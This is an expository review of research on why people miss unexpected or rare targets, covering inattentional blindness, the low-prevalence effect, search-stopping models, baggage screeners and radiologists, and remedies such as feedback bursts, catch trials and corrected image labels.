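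Nartker and colleagues examined this in five online experiments with about 25,000 participants. The first used a version of Mack and Rock's crosses, with a red line appearing at the left or right of the display. Of 374 people, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on. 63.6% answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

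At least some of those who denied noticing the line must have taken in something about it, but not necessarily all of them. The group would have scored the same if about 27% of them had known which side it was on and the rest had guessed.

In the third experiment, people rated how sure they were of their answer. The 204 who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing unusual still located the line better than chance as a group (d′ = 0.34), so the result does not come only from people who were unsure. But 601 people who were a little less confident did no better than chance, which is odd if awareness comes in degrees and confidence reflects it.

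The remaining sensitivity was much weaker in the largest experiment, where an orange or green shape moved across the display for five seconds. The 2,339 people who denied noticing it were slightly better than chance at choosing its color (d′ = 0.12, equivalent to about 52% correct) and its shape (d′ = 0.23, about 55%). They could not reliably choose which side it had been on.

To measure the criterion, the researchers also asked people who had seen no extra object whether they had noticed one. In the largest experiment, 7% of them said yes, compared with 71% of people who had been shown an object. Because each person gave only one answer, the researchers treated the whole group as a single observer, with a d′ of 2.01 and a conservative criterion of 0.45. In the two other experiments that included this comparison, the criterion was 0.31 and 0.85.

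Taken at face value, these figures mean that many of the misses came from reluctance to report the object. With the same sensitivity but a neutral criterion, the group in the largest experiment would have reported it about 84% of the time instead of 71%, and the false alarm rate would have risen from 7% to 16%.

Pooling people in this way can mislead, though, much as lapses do in studies of long watches. Suppose a quarter of the people perceive nothing, while the rest have a d′ of 3 and a neutral criterion. The rest report the object 93% of the time, and everyone gives a false alarm 7% of the time when there is no object. The group then has a hit rate of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 7%, and the formula gives a criterion of 0.46, although nobody was reluctant to say yes. The few people who perceived the object but still answered no could also push the group's guesses about its features above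 chance.

Nartker and colleagues conclude that inattention weakens perception of an object but doesn't eliminate it, and more tentatively that people remain partly conscious of what they fail to report. The experiments show that some people who denied noticing an object had still taken in something about it, but not how many had or whether they were conscious of it.

Another possibility is that people see the object but forget it before anyone asks. The CCTV experiment counts against this as the main cause. Näsholm and colleagues also recorded what participants said during the scene, and if forgetting were the main cause, more people should have mentioned the woman then than remembered her later. Instead, 80% failed to report her accurately while watching, compared with 66% in the questionnaire. Some participants may have seen her but been too busy describing the theft to mention her, and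 the questions may have reminded them of her.

A monitor who sees something and keeps quiet protects people no better than one who sees nothing, because nobody responds to an unreported threat. Both are misses, but the difference matters for prevention because asking operators to report anything doubtful would recover only the misses caused by reluctance. A supervisor also can't ask which side the threat was on, as the experimenters did, because that requires already knowing there was a threat.

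### How far a gorilla stands in for a threat

Hults and colleagues set strict conditions for a test of inattentional blindness. The object must be completely unexpected, the main task must not require people to detect it, and the researchers must directly measure whether people notice it. Many of the 14 medical papers they reviewed did not clearly meet these conditions, often because they used several "unexpected" objects, and someone who has spotted one may start looking for more.

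It is hard to design a realistic study in which the object is both important and completely unexpected. A gorilla in a lung scan is unexpected, but radiologists have no need to find one. A breast mass matters to the patient, but radiologists know that they should report incidental findings, so they may give some attention to the possibility of one. Participants in the studies with a parcel in an alley or a gun in a car may have done the same, since they were supposed to be alert to threats. Most real threats are probably more expected than the gorilla but less expected than a target that people are actively searching for. People can also miss a target they are searching for if it is rare.

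People probably miss things that matter to their work less often than they miss a gorilla. In the CCTV experiment, participants missed the pirate more often than the parcel, and the radiologists missed the gorilla more often than the breast mass or the lymph nodes. But the CCTV experiment may have been easier than real monitoring in other ways. Näsholm's participants watched one sharp picture, while real operators often have several screens and poorer images. The woman with the parcel also looked straight into the camera, which someone planting a bomb would presumably avoid.

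The percentage of people who miss the object depends heavily on the experimenter's choices. Robson and Tangen adjusted their gorillas until about half the people in a pilot study noticed them. In an online survey that Hults and colleagues describe, 95% of 699 anesthesiologists and trainees failed to report a gorilla's head hidden in the shadow of the heart on a chest X-ray. These studies are good evidence that trained people can miss conspicuous objects, but they don't show how often the staff of a particular airport or hospital will miss them.

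Knowing whether a miss was due to inattentional blindness or to divided attention can still be useful. Tests of attention and memory predict how well people divide their attention between things they know may appear. But an analysis of 74 samples found little relationship between cognitive ability and noticing unexpected objects, so an employer can't expect to prevent misses of unexpected objects by hiring people who score well on these tests. Hults and colleagues suggest adding a reviewer with a different task or expectations, who might be expecting the object. A second radiologist who is also searching for lung nodules may miss the same breast mass as the first.

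## Rare targets and the decision to stop searching, from 2005

People also miss things they are actively looking for, and they miss a larger share of them when they are rare. Signs of this appeared in vigilance experiments in the 1960s, when W. P. Colquhoun and Alan Baddeley showed observers a series of circle arrays and asked them to respond whenever one circle was slightly larger than the rest. Observers were more likely to miss the larger circle when fewer arrays contained one. But each array disappeared after a set time, and Wolfe points out that screeners and radiologists can search an image for as long as they choose.

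### The 2005 experiment

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task. Each display showed overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects on a noisy background, and volunteers had to say whether one of the objects was a tool. After each answer, the computer showed them whether they were right.

Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists now call this rise in the miss rate as targets become rarer the *low-prevalence effect*.

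Volunteers also answered "absent" faster when tools were rare. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people search a little less after each correct "absent" answer, until they stop in less time than it usually takes to find a tool. A miss makes people slow down again, but misses are infrequent when there are few tools to miss. At the rates above, a volunteer would miss a tool about once in 29 displays at 50% prevalence, but only once in 333 at 1%.

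### Hasty key presses

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff proposed that people often see a rare target but have already pressed "absent" out of habit. They had 20 young adults look for a tool among photographs of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Ten of them could reverse their last answer by pressing another key during the next display.

| Displays with a tool | Missed, no correction key | Missed with the key, before corrections | Missed with the key, after corrections |
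|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

People used the key almost entirely to correct misses. Those without it slowed down after missing a rare tool, even though nobody told them about the miss, so they had probably noticed some of their own errors.

Fleck and Mitroff concluded from limited evidence that prevalence does not affect the error rate when people can correct themselves. They tested ten people, who each saw 20 rare tools. Even after corrections, participants missed 10% of the rare tools and 4% of the common ones, and the study was too small to show whether that difference was real.

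Wolfe's laboratory later gave people the same chance to correct themselves while searching simulated X-rays of baggage, and they still missed more weapons when weapons were rare. The images probably explain the difference. A hammer among toys and fruit is easy to recognize, so someone who presses too soon realizes the mistake at once, but they may never notice a knife in a cluttered X-ray. In another experiment, the laboratory tried to slow people down with "speeding tickets" for answering too fast, but they still missed many rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff objected that these people may have just waited before starting to search.

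### A stricter criterion and earlier quitting

Rarity could also make observers more conservative, which would reduce false alarms along with hits. Both fell among Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers without the key, whose false-alarm rate was 0.70% at 50% prevalence, 0.22% at 10% and 0.06% at 2%. By the usual formulas, d′ stayed at about 3.7, while c rose from 0.6 to 1.0 to 1.4. These values are rough because they come from group averages and only about four to seven false alarms at each prevalence level.

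In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026), Caruso, Fox and colleagues found the same pattern in 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with targets in 1 to 30% of displays to one with targets in 40 to 60%. Observers were much more conservative about reporting a target when targets were rare, by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity fell by 0.13, which was not statistically significant (−0.11 to 0.37).

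The true shift in criterion may be smaller than 1.80. Small studies reported the largest shifts, and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data. The shift was also larger when people were told after each display whether they were right, and real screeners seldom get this feedback. In some judgments of ambiguous items, people who get no feedback do the opposite and count a wider range of items as targets when targets are rare.

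The steady d′ may also be misleading. As with Sterchi's baggage screeners, d′ can change when only the criterion has moved. Here the error would make observers look more sensitive as they became more conservative, which could cancel out a small real loss of sensitivity.

People stop searching sooner when targets are rare, and a stricter criterion for reporting a target doesn't explain this. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) gradually lowered prevalence from 100% to zero over 500 displays. As prevalence fell, people's criterion became stricter and they answered "absent" sooner, but their sensitivity and the time they took to find a target did not change with prevalence.

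Wolfe and Van Wert therefore proposed a model with two thresholds. The searcher attends to one object at a time and applies a criterion to decide whether it is a target. If it passes, the searcher reports it. Otherwise the searcher moves on to the next object or, if the *quitting threshold* has been reached, reports that nothing is there. When targets are rare, the criterion becomes stricter and the quitting threshold drops, so the searcher gives up sooner.

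The effects of the two changes multiply, because a searcher must both reach a target and recognize it. Suppose a searcher normally gets to 97% of targets before quitting and recognizes 96% of those, for a miss rate of 7%. If rarity reduces these figures to 80% and 88%, the miss rate rises to 30%. Quitting early also reduces false alarms, because a searcher who examines fewer objects has fewer chances to mistake one for a weapon. So a rise in c, calculated from answers about whole displays, can't show which threshold moved.

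### Evidence from eye movements and mind wandering

Eye tracking can help distinguish incomplete searches from failures to recognize a target. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) reports results from a 2016 experiment by Chad Peltier and Mark Becker in which targets appeared in 10% of trials. People had never looked at the target in 76% of misses, and had looked at it without reporting it in the other 24%. When targets were rare, people also inspected fewer objects before answering "absent". They spent less time on each harmless object and more on each target, as one would expect if they had become quicker to dismiss objects and slower to accept them as targets. The 76% describes only misses of rare targets, so it doesn't show how much of the increase in misses caused by rarity came from incomplete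 searches.

Someone who never looked at the target may have quit early or looked in the wrong places. Donnelly and colleagues describe experiments in which people relied on color to guide their eyes when objects of the target's color were often targets, and much less when they usually weren't. Most orange and blue objects in baggage are harmless, so screeners may stop using color, their most helpful cue. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that showing people extra examples of one target made them look earlier at objects resembling it. The share of targets they missed without looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, although they inspected about as many objects as before.

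People may also miss rare targets because searching for them is boring. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked people whether their minds were wandering. On displays with a T, the 10% group reported more mind wandering than the 50% group, and people in both groups missed more Ts when their minds wandered. In most of the statistical comparisons, adding prevalence to a model that already included mind wandering did little to improve its predictions of people's answers. The researchers concluded that mind wandering explains much, but not all, of the low-prevalence effect.

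Mind wandering cannot explain why people quit early, because it made them slower to answer "absent", while rarity makes them faster. The evidence on misses is also limited, because each person in the low-prevalence group saw only about 35 target displays that were followed by a probe. The researchers gave no feedback, so that people wouldn't attribute their errors to mind wandering. But Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers seem to have noticed some of their misses without feedback, so people in this study may have done the same.

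### Moving scenes with no image to finish

A CCTV or sonar operator watches a continuous scene and never answers "absent". If quitting early caused most of the low-prevalence effect, the effect should be much smaller in this kind of work. Becker and colleagues (2024) tested this online with 193 people who looked for a T or an L among similar shapes. Some people saw 240 still displays for six seconds each. Others watched 24 shapes drift across the screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key only when they saw a target. In both tasks, a target appeared in either 10% or 40% of the six-second periods.

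People caught 48% of the common targets and 44% of the rare ones, averaged over still and moving displays. They caught fewer targets in moving displays, including only 37% of the rare ones, but rarity had about the same effect in both. In a second experiment, 115 people looked for both letters at once, and one letter appeared four times as often as the other. Half the displays contained a target, so people had no reason to quit sooner for the rarer letter. They still caught it less often, 37% of the time compared with 41% for the more common letter.

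Becker and colleagues explain the results of both experiments with an *activation threshold*, or how conspicuous or target-like an object must be before people examine it closely. If rarity raises this threshold, people searching a still display have fewer objects to check and finish sooner. In the moving display, people mostly caught targets near the upper center of the screen, which suggests they watched one region and let the shapes drift into it. With a higher threshold, more targets would pass through that region unchecked.

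The experiment is a weaker test of early quitting than it seems, because the still displays also stayed up for six seconds whatever people pressed. Quitting early therefore saved no time in either condition, which may be why the effects were only about five percentage points. People watching the moving shapes may also have stopped searching for a while, and the researchers couldn't have detected this form of quitting without eye tracking.

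Other studies have mostly had similar results. In 2022, Chan and Chan found a strong effect of rarity with stationary shapes that slowly changed color, although an earlier study with a similar task had not. In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes* (2025), Paavola and Moore, who were interested in work like lifeguarding, had participants watch disks fade in and out and catch any that stayed faint for too long. The low-prevalence effect appeared here too. Having participants also respond to occasional red flashes narrowed the gap in misses between rare and common events, but only because they then missed more of the common ones.

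### The best criterion for a rare target

So far, a conservative criterion has looked like a fault, but for a rare target it can be the best choice. Let *p* be the prevalence, and let a miss cost *r* times as much as a false alarm. For a given amount of evidence *x*, let *w(x)* be the height of the weapon curve and *h(x)* the height of the harmless curve. Clearing the bag risks a miss, with an expected cost proportional to *p* × *w(x)* × *r*. Rejecting it risks a false alarm, with an expected cost proportional to (1 − *p*) × *h(x)*. The observer should reject the bag when the first cost is greater, which means when

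w(x) / h(x) > (1 − p) / (p × r)

The left side is how many times likelier this evidence is from a bag with a weapon than from a harmless one. If both curves are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1, and *x* is measured from the midpoint between them, the natural logarithm of the left side is simply d′ × *x*. Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by d′ gives the best criterion:

c = (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p) / (p × r)]

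The table applies this to an observer with d′ = 2.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Best c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 1.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | 1,000 | −1.2 | 98% | 56% |

At 1% prevalence, 100 of 10,000 bags contain weapons. If misses and false alarms count equally, an observer who makes as few errors as possible misses 90 of the weapons and stops about five harmless bags, for a total of about 95 errors. An observer who never reports a weapon makes 100 errors, and one who keeps c at 0 makes nearly 1,600. If a miss counts 99 times as much as a false alarm, this exactly offsets the rarity of weapons, and the best value of c is 0 again.

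### When missing rare targets is a mistake

By this standard, Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers did not overreact to how rare targets were. Their criterion rose by about 0.8 as prevalence fell from 50% to 2%, but minimizing errors with their d′ of 3.7 would have required a rise of about 1.05.

The researchers had told the volunteers to treat the task like airport security, where they must not miss a dangerous item but must keep things moving. At 2% prevalence, anyone who considered a miss 49 times as serious as a false alarm should have kept c at 0, but the volunteers' c was 1.4. They faced no penalty for missing a hammer. They received $15 or course credit, and the session, which took about 80 minutes, ended sooner if they answered quickly.

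Quitting early can be reasonable for the same reason. Suppose a searcher has checked half of a display without finding anything and would have recognized a target there. The chance that a target is in the other half is 33% at 50% prevalence and 0.5% at 1% prevalence. If the searcher's time matters, it may make sense to stop at that point when prevalence is 1% but not when it is 50%.

Real screeners may face similar incentives. A false alarm delays the queue immediately, while a missed knife usually goes unnoticed. A screener who responds to these incentives will flag fewer bags than passengers would want, and the fault then lies mainly with how the job rewards people. The screener makes a mistake of their own if they require more evidence to flag a bag than they would after thinking about the consequences, or if they stop searching out of habit.

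According to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. When reward and prevalence favoured different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect.

### Missing a second target

Searchers may also stop too soon after finding something. A *subsequent search miss* occurs when someone who has found one target overlooks a second that they would probably have found if it had been alone. Radiologists, who first described the problem, called it "satisfaction of search" because they assumed that finding one abnormality satisfied the searcher, who then stopped looking. Such a miss is especially dangerous when the first finding is a false alarm and the second is cancer. In baggage screening, the first find may lead to a hand search that turns up the second item.

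Early tests cast doubt on this explanation. Kevin Berbaum and colleagues added an artificial nodule to some chest X-rays that already showed a real abnormality. Radiologists then missed the real abnormality more often, but they spent as long on these images as on the others.

Psychologists have proposed two other explanations. One is that the first target creates a *perceptual set*, so the searcher looks for more of the same and overlooks anything different. *The Role of Working Memory in Dual-Target Visual Search* cites experiments in which people missed fewer second targets when these shared more features with the first. The other is *resource depletion*, which means that keeping track of the first target leaves less attention for the second. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* reports strong support for this, including more misses when the second target is in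 a cluttered area. But the review adds that the theory doesn't explain why the first target would keep using attention after the searcher has found it.

Readers can also stop searching early without much change in their total viewing time. In a later CT study by Berbaum's group, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained an added nodule and 12 seconds less on the remaining slices. Their total time barely changed, although they had searched the rest of the scan less thoroughly.

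Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, measured more directly how people search after the first find. They hid faint, semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles, where the dense branches resembled the texture of breast tissue. Each scene had one face that was easy to see and one that was hard to see. The researchers also made versions with only one of the two faces, so they could compare how often people found the same hard face with and without the easy one. Participants had an average of 30 seconds per scene, not counting the time they spent reporting a face.

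Sixty people without medical training and a smaller group of radiologists all searched for the faces, and both groups found fewer of the hard ones when an easy one was also present. They tended to stop searching early after finding the easy face, and the drop was largest among those who stopped soonest. Hollingworth and colleagues concluded that stopping early was a substantial cause of the misses.

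This is good evidence that early quitting contributes, at least under time pressure. It doesn't exclude the other explanations, because people who stop early may also differ in how carefully they look. It's also unclear whether stopping early was a sensible response to rarity, since about a third of the scenes with an easy face also contained a hard one.

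## Professional screeners and rare threats, tests and remedies to 2026

Most of the people who missed rare targets in the laboratory were volunteers with little at stake. Airport screeners and radiologists have far more training, and they know the harm a miss can cause. Most studies have still found that professionals also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

### Airport officers and cytologists

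Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested 125 US airport screeners during the final evaluation of their training (*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, 2013). According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners searched five sets of X-rayed bags for guns, knives and bombs. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth, where they were common. The screeners spotted weapons better in the fourth set, and some of this improvement carried over to the fifth.

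Practice may explain part of the improvement, since the sets with rare weapons mostly came first. The officers were also new to the job. But *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, an hour-long simulation with airport screeners, also found that their criterion shifted with the share of bags that contained a threat.

In 2011, Karla Evans and colleagues tested cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer. A group in Boston missed 17% of abnormal images when half the images were abnormal and 30% when few were. In South Wales, another group's miss rate rose from 27% to 42%. The two groups saw different images, so these figures don't show that either group was better.

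### Cancers slipped into routine screening

The people in all these tests knew they were being tested. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured misses during real work. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service, with invented names and patient records. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognizing an inserted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing that it was a study.

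In the clinic, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases. In the laboratory, they missed 12% and wrongly flagged 27%, but the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. So most of the missed cancers were visible to a radiologist under other conditions.

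Wolfe suggests that rarity may cause perhaps half of the misses in cancer screening. That estimate assumes rarity explains most of the gap between the clinic and the laboratory, but the two differed in other ways. Flagging a healthy woman in the clinic means more tests for her and more work for the hospital, whereas it had no consequences in the laboratory, so readers there had less reason to hold back. Evans and colleagues reply that radiologists should be more motivated with real patients, which is plausible but doesn't address the consequences of false alarms.

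Their figures also suggest that sensitivity changed along with the criterion. By the usual formulas, c was 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, while d′ was 1.4 and 1.8 respectively. The gap in sensitivity is larger if we allow for unequal curves, using the ratio s that earlier studies found for baggage. Radiologists may discriminate less well when cancer is rare, or they may read better in a quiet session without other duties. The clinic figure is based on one reading of each of 50 cancers, so chance could also have moved it by several points.

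A cleaner comparison is hardly possible, because radiologists would notice at once if half the women in a real clinic had cancer, and a laboratory test at 0.3% prevalence would need thousands of healthy cases.

### Why some laboratory tests disagree

In 2003, David Gur and colleagues reported that the prevalence of disease did not affect readers' performance in a laboratory. They measured performance with the *area under the curve*, the chance that a reader rates a random diseased case as more suspicious than a random healthy one. This measure depends on how well the reader ranks cases, so it doesn't change if the reader only becomes more reluctant to act on a suspicion, even if they then miss many more cancers.

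Gur's group reanalyzed the data in 2008 and found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, in a way that fits a shift in criterion. The 2003 result is therefore evidence against a loss of sensitivity, but it does not rule out more misses. Findings on sensitivity still conflict, since prevalence had no effect on it in Gur's laboratory, but sensitivity was lower at low prevalence among the new airport officers and, apparently, among the hospital radiologists.

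In another laboratory study, radiologists missed rare abnormalities less often than a common one, the opposite of the usual effect. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013), Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues had ten radiologists and ten novices search single slices of lung scans. A slice could contain a cancer (2% of slices), a ground-glass nodule, which can be an early cancer (8%), or a bulla, which usually has no medical importance (40%). Radiologists missed 1.5% of the cancers, 1.7% of the nodules and 4.3% of the bullae. Novices missed 11.5% of the cancers, 8.7% of the nodules and 6.7% of the bullae, although these differences were not statistically significant.

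Radiologists may have looked harder for the lesions that matter. They also often leave a single bulla out of their reports, so habit may explain some of the missed bullae. But the lesions were large and easy to recognize, and half of the slices contained one, whereas nearly every image in a real screening program is normal. The study suggests that knowing a lesion is serious can make up for its rarity when other lesions are common, but we can't tell from it what happens when all lesions are rare.

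### Ultra-rare items and failed covert tests

Even a prevalence of 1% is high for many specific threats. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, give the example of architectural distortion, a sign of breast cancer that appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms. No laboratory could show volunteers enough images to study targets this rare, so Mitroff and Biggs used data from *Airport Scanner*, a phone game in which players search simulated baggage. Medical Xpress's *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013) reports more than 20 million searches.

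Detection fell as items became rarer, following the logarithm of their frequency, and this relationship explained 92% of the variation. Under a logarithmic rule, every tenfold drop in frequency lowers detection by the same number of percentage points, so going from one bag in 1,000 to one in 10,000 would lower it as much as going from one in 10 to one in 100.

The players were not screeners, and missing a bomb had no real-world consequences. They also had less chance to learn what the rarest items looked like, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the decline. Real screeners have the same problem, though, unless they see rare items more often in training than at work.

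The Transportation Security Administration failed to stop 95% of the dangerous items in a covert internal test of real checkpoints by the US Department of Homeland Security in 2015, according to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites 95% as the miss rate of baggage screeners, alongside 30% for radiologists.

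The figure can't support that comparison. It shows that checkpoints let most of the test items through, which is a serious failure. It doesn't show how many of those items screeners overlooked on an X-ray, since a checkpoint can also fail at the body scan or the hand search. It also can't show that rarity caused the failures, because the tests weren't compared with a period when threats were common. We would need the false-alarm rate as well to tell whether screeners were reluctant to stop people or unable to recognize the items.

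### Bursts of frequent targets

In 2007, Wolfe's laboratory tried seven ways of reducing misses of rare weapons in simulated baggage, including having two people search together and making people slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only method that worked was adding short bursts of searches in which weapons were common and people got feedback after each bag.

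In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) describe a procedure in which volunteers searched 1,000 bags without feedback, and 2% of the bags contained a weapon. At intervals, the volunteers also searched ten bursts of 40 bags with feedback, and half of these bags contained a weapon. The volunteers then missed no larger a share of weapons when weapons were rare than when they were common. But they also raised more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had mainly made them readier to report a weapon.

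Bursts did more for professionals, making the criterion more liberal and also raising d′ among both the cytologists and the new airport officers. The unequal curves that distort d′ in baggage screening usually make it fall as the criterion becomes more liberal, so they don't easily explain a rise. If sensitivity really improved, these professionals could catch more threats without raising more false alarms, as long as their criterion didn't become too liberal.

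Ten bursts of 40 add 400 practice bags to every 1,000 real ones, which takes about 40 minutes at six seconds a bag. Chen and Howe note that the effect wears off within a few dozen images, so the effect of one burst at the start of a shift would probably not last.

### Instructions, rewards and training on harmless items

A simpler remedy is to tell screeners to be stricter. Sterchi and colleagues told them to clear a bag only after recognizing everything in it, which raised the hit rate for familiar threats by 11 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 16. The hit rate for threats that screeners had never seen in training rose about as much, from 58% to 71%. Screeners also took longer to clear a harmless bag, 11.2 seconds on average instead of 6.8.

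Rewards can also help, as unequal rewards did in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*. An employer who pays only for hits should expect more false alarms, because the payment works like a larger penalty for misses. For an observer with a d′ of 2 at 1% prevalence, a penalty large enough to cut misses from 16% to 2% also raises false alarms from 16% to 56%.

Better recognition could reduce misses without raising false alarms. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* describes training in which novices learned to recognize 14 categories of permitted items. The theory is that people who can quickly dismiss harmless items will notice whatever is left. This suits baggage screening, where the next threat may look unlike anything seen in training. Across four experiments, novices trained this way searched simulated baggage effectively, and their sensitivity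 improved. But working screeners already recognize common permitted items such as hair dryers, so they may gain less than novices.

### Threat image projection

Airports already make threats less rare through threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that the system also gives screeners feedback and lets managers measure screeners' hit rates. Many countries require the system. At many European airports, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before returning to work.

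Screeners catch about 80 to 90% of the inserted threats, but some of these are easy to recognize as fakes. In interviews, screeners described guns lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put one, and objects that seemed to pass through other items. The researchers then had 51 screeners rate 600 images from one airport, where the average hit rate was 88%. After correcting for the sample's larger share of missed images, they estimated that 24% of the images contained visible flaws and 26% showed an unrealistic scenario. About a third had at least one of these problems. The problems were much more common when the system placed the threat among loose items in a tray (65%) than in a bag (8%).

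Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the system still serves its purpose, since two thirds of the images looked realistic. That is a reasonable case for keeping it, but it doesn't show that the system makes screeners better at finding real weapons. A screener who has learned to spot badly placed images will score well without that skill. Managers also need to look at false alarms, since a screener can raise the hit rate just by rejecting more bags.

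The type of threat inserted probably matters too. Chen and Howe describe laboratory work in which adding frequent tools helped people find a rare tool, but a water bottle that appeared in 44% of bags did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. A system that mostly inserts guns may therefore do little to help screeners detect bombs.

### Catch trials or a second reader

Chen and Howe wondered whether the second reader's time in breast screening would be better spent on *catch trials*, extra images that always contain a target. They tested this in Melbourne, mostly with students.

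Under the usual procedure, two people searched each image independently, and a reviewer settled disagreements. Under the new procedure, one person searched each image, which freed enough time to add catch trials with feedback. The catch trials raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Two reviewers checked anything the searcher reported, and the report stood if at least one of them agreed. Searchers knew about the extra targets, as radiologists would also have to.

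In the first experiment, the target was a faint letter T. Catch trials probably raised the hit rate (the odds were about 9 to 1 that it was higher) and the false-alarm rate (6 to 1). There was weak evidence that sensitivity improved. The second experiment used blurred disks that looked more like tumors. The odds of a higher hit rate were again about 9 to 1, but the false-alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity stayed roughly the same.

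Chen and Howe had hoped to follow the experiments with a clinical trial but advised against one. Their results don't rule out a benefit for radiologists, who might respond differently from students. The size of the effect is also uncertain because each experiment tested only 13 searchers under both procedures. Still, a screening program that called back a fifth of healthy women would overwhelm its clinics, so anyone who proposes catch trials bears the burden of proof.

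### When more votes make things worse

Adding readers works badly as a remedy for misses if they all tend to miss the same things. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied this problem among people who label images to train AI systems in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. They reanalyzed an experiment in which students decided whether white blood cells were cancerous "blast" cells. When 10% of the cells were blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of them. Majority votes of three, five or seven students had higher miss rates.

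To see why, let *p* be the chance that one person recognizes a blast. A majority of three recognizes it if all three do, with probability p³, or if exactly two do, with probability 3p²(1 − p). The chance of success is therefore

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This is smaller than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. With a miss rate of 51.1%, *p* is 0.489 and the formula gives 0.4835, so three independent voters would miss 51.6% of the blasts and seven would miss about 52.4%.

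Both the majority rule and the voters contribute to the problem. The table also uses an illustrative false-alarm rate of 5% on harmless cells for each person.

| Rule for reporting a blast | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person reports it | 51.1% | 5% |
| At least two of three report it | 51.6% | 0.7% |
| At least one of three reports it | 13.3% | 14.3% |

A majority vote mostly removes false alarms. If misses matter more, a single report should be enough to trigger another look, and someone must then handle the extra false alarms. All these figures assume independent errors. If some cells are so hard that everyone misses them, no voting rule will catch them, and the last row of the table is too optimistic.

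### Feedback and probabilities in a field experiment

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users label medical images in contests for small prizes. Blasts made up 20% of the cells that needed labels. Another third of the images had known answers, and users got feedback only on these. Blasts appeared in 20% of the feedback images for half the groups and in 50% for the others. Some users answered yes or no, while others gave the probability that a cell was a blast.

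Balanced feedback reduced misses and increased false alarms, whichever way people answered. The feedback images also changed how often people saw a blast. Blasts appeared in 50% of the feedback images, which made up a third of the total, and in 20% of the rest, so these users saw blasts in 30% of all images. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of being told the answers from the effect of seeing more blasts, though this may not matter to a platform that only wants better labels.

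The researchers also corrected the stated probabilities afterward, using the images with known answers. If *p* is the stated probability and f(p) the corrected one, the correction is

ln[f(p) / (1 − f(p))] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

Raising β increases every probability, while α controls how far apart they are. For example, with α at 1 and β at 1.2, a stated 30% becomes 59%, so a cell that would have counted as harmless counts as a blast. The researchers fitted α and β for each person, averaged the corrected answers of nine people, and then fitted the formula again to the averages. The table shows approximate results for users whose feedback contained 20% blasts.

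| Source of the label | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, yes/no or probability | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, after individual correction | 58% | 3% |
| Nine people, yes/no vote | 28% | under 3% |
| Nine people, after individual correction only | 55% | under 3% |
| Nine people, after both corrections | 9% | 3% |

Correcting each person's answers greatly increased misses but reduced the total number of errors. Among 1,000 cells, one person made roughly 150 to 200 errors before the correction and 140 after it. When blasts are uncommon, the accurate probability that a doubtful cell is a blast is often below 50%, so counting only cells above 50% as blasts misses many of them. A conservative criterion minimizes errors for a rare target for the same reason.

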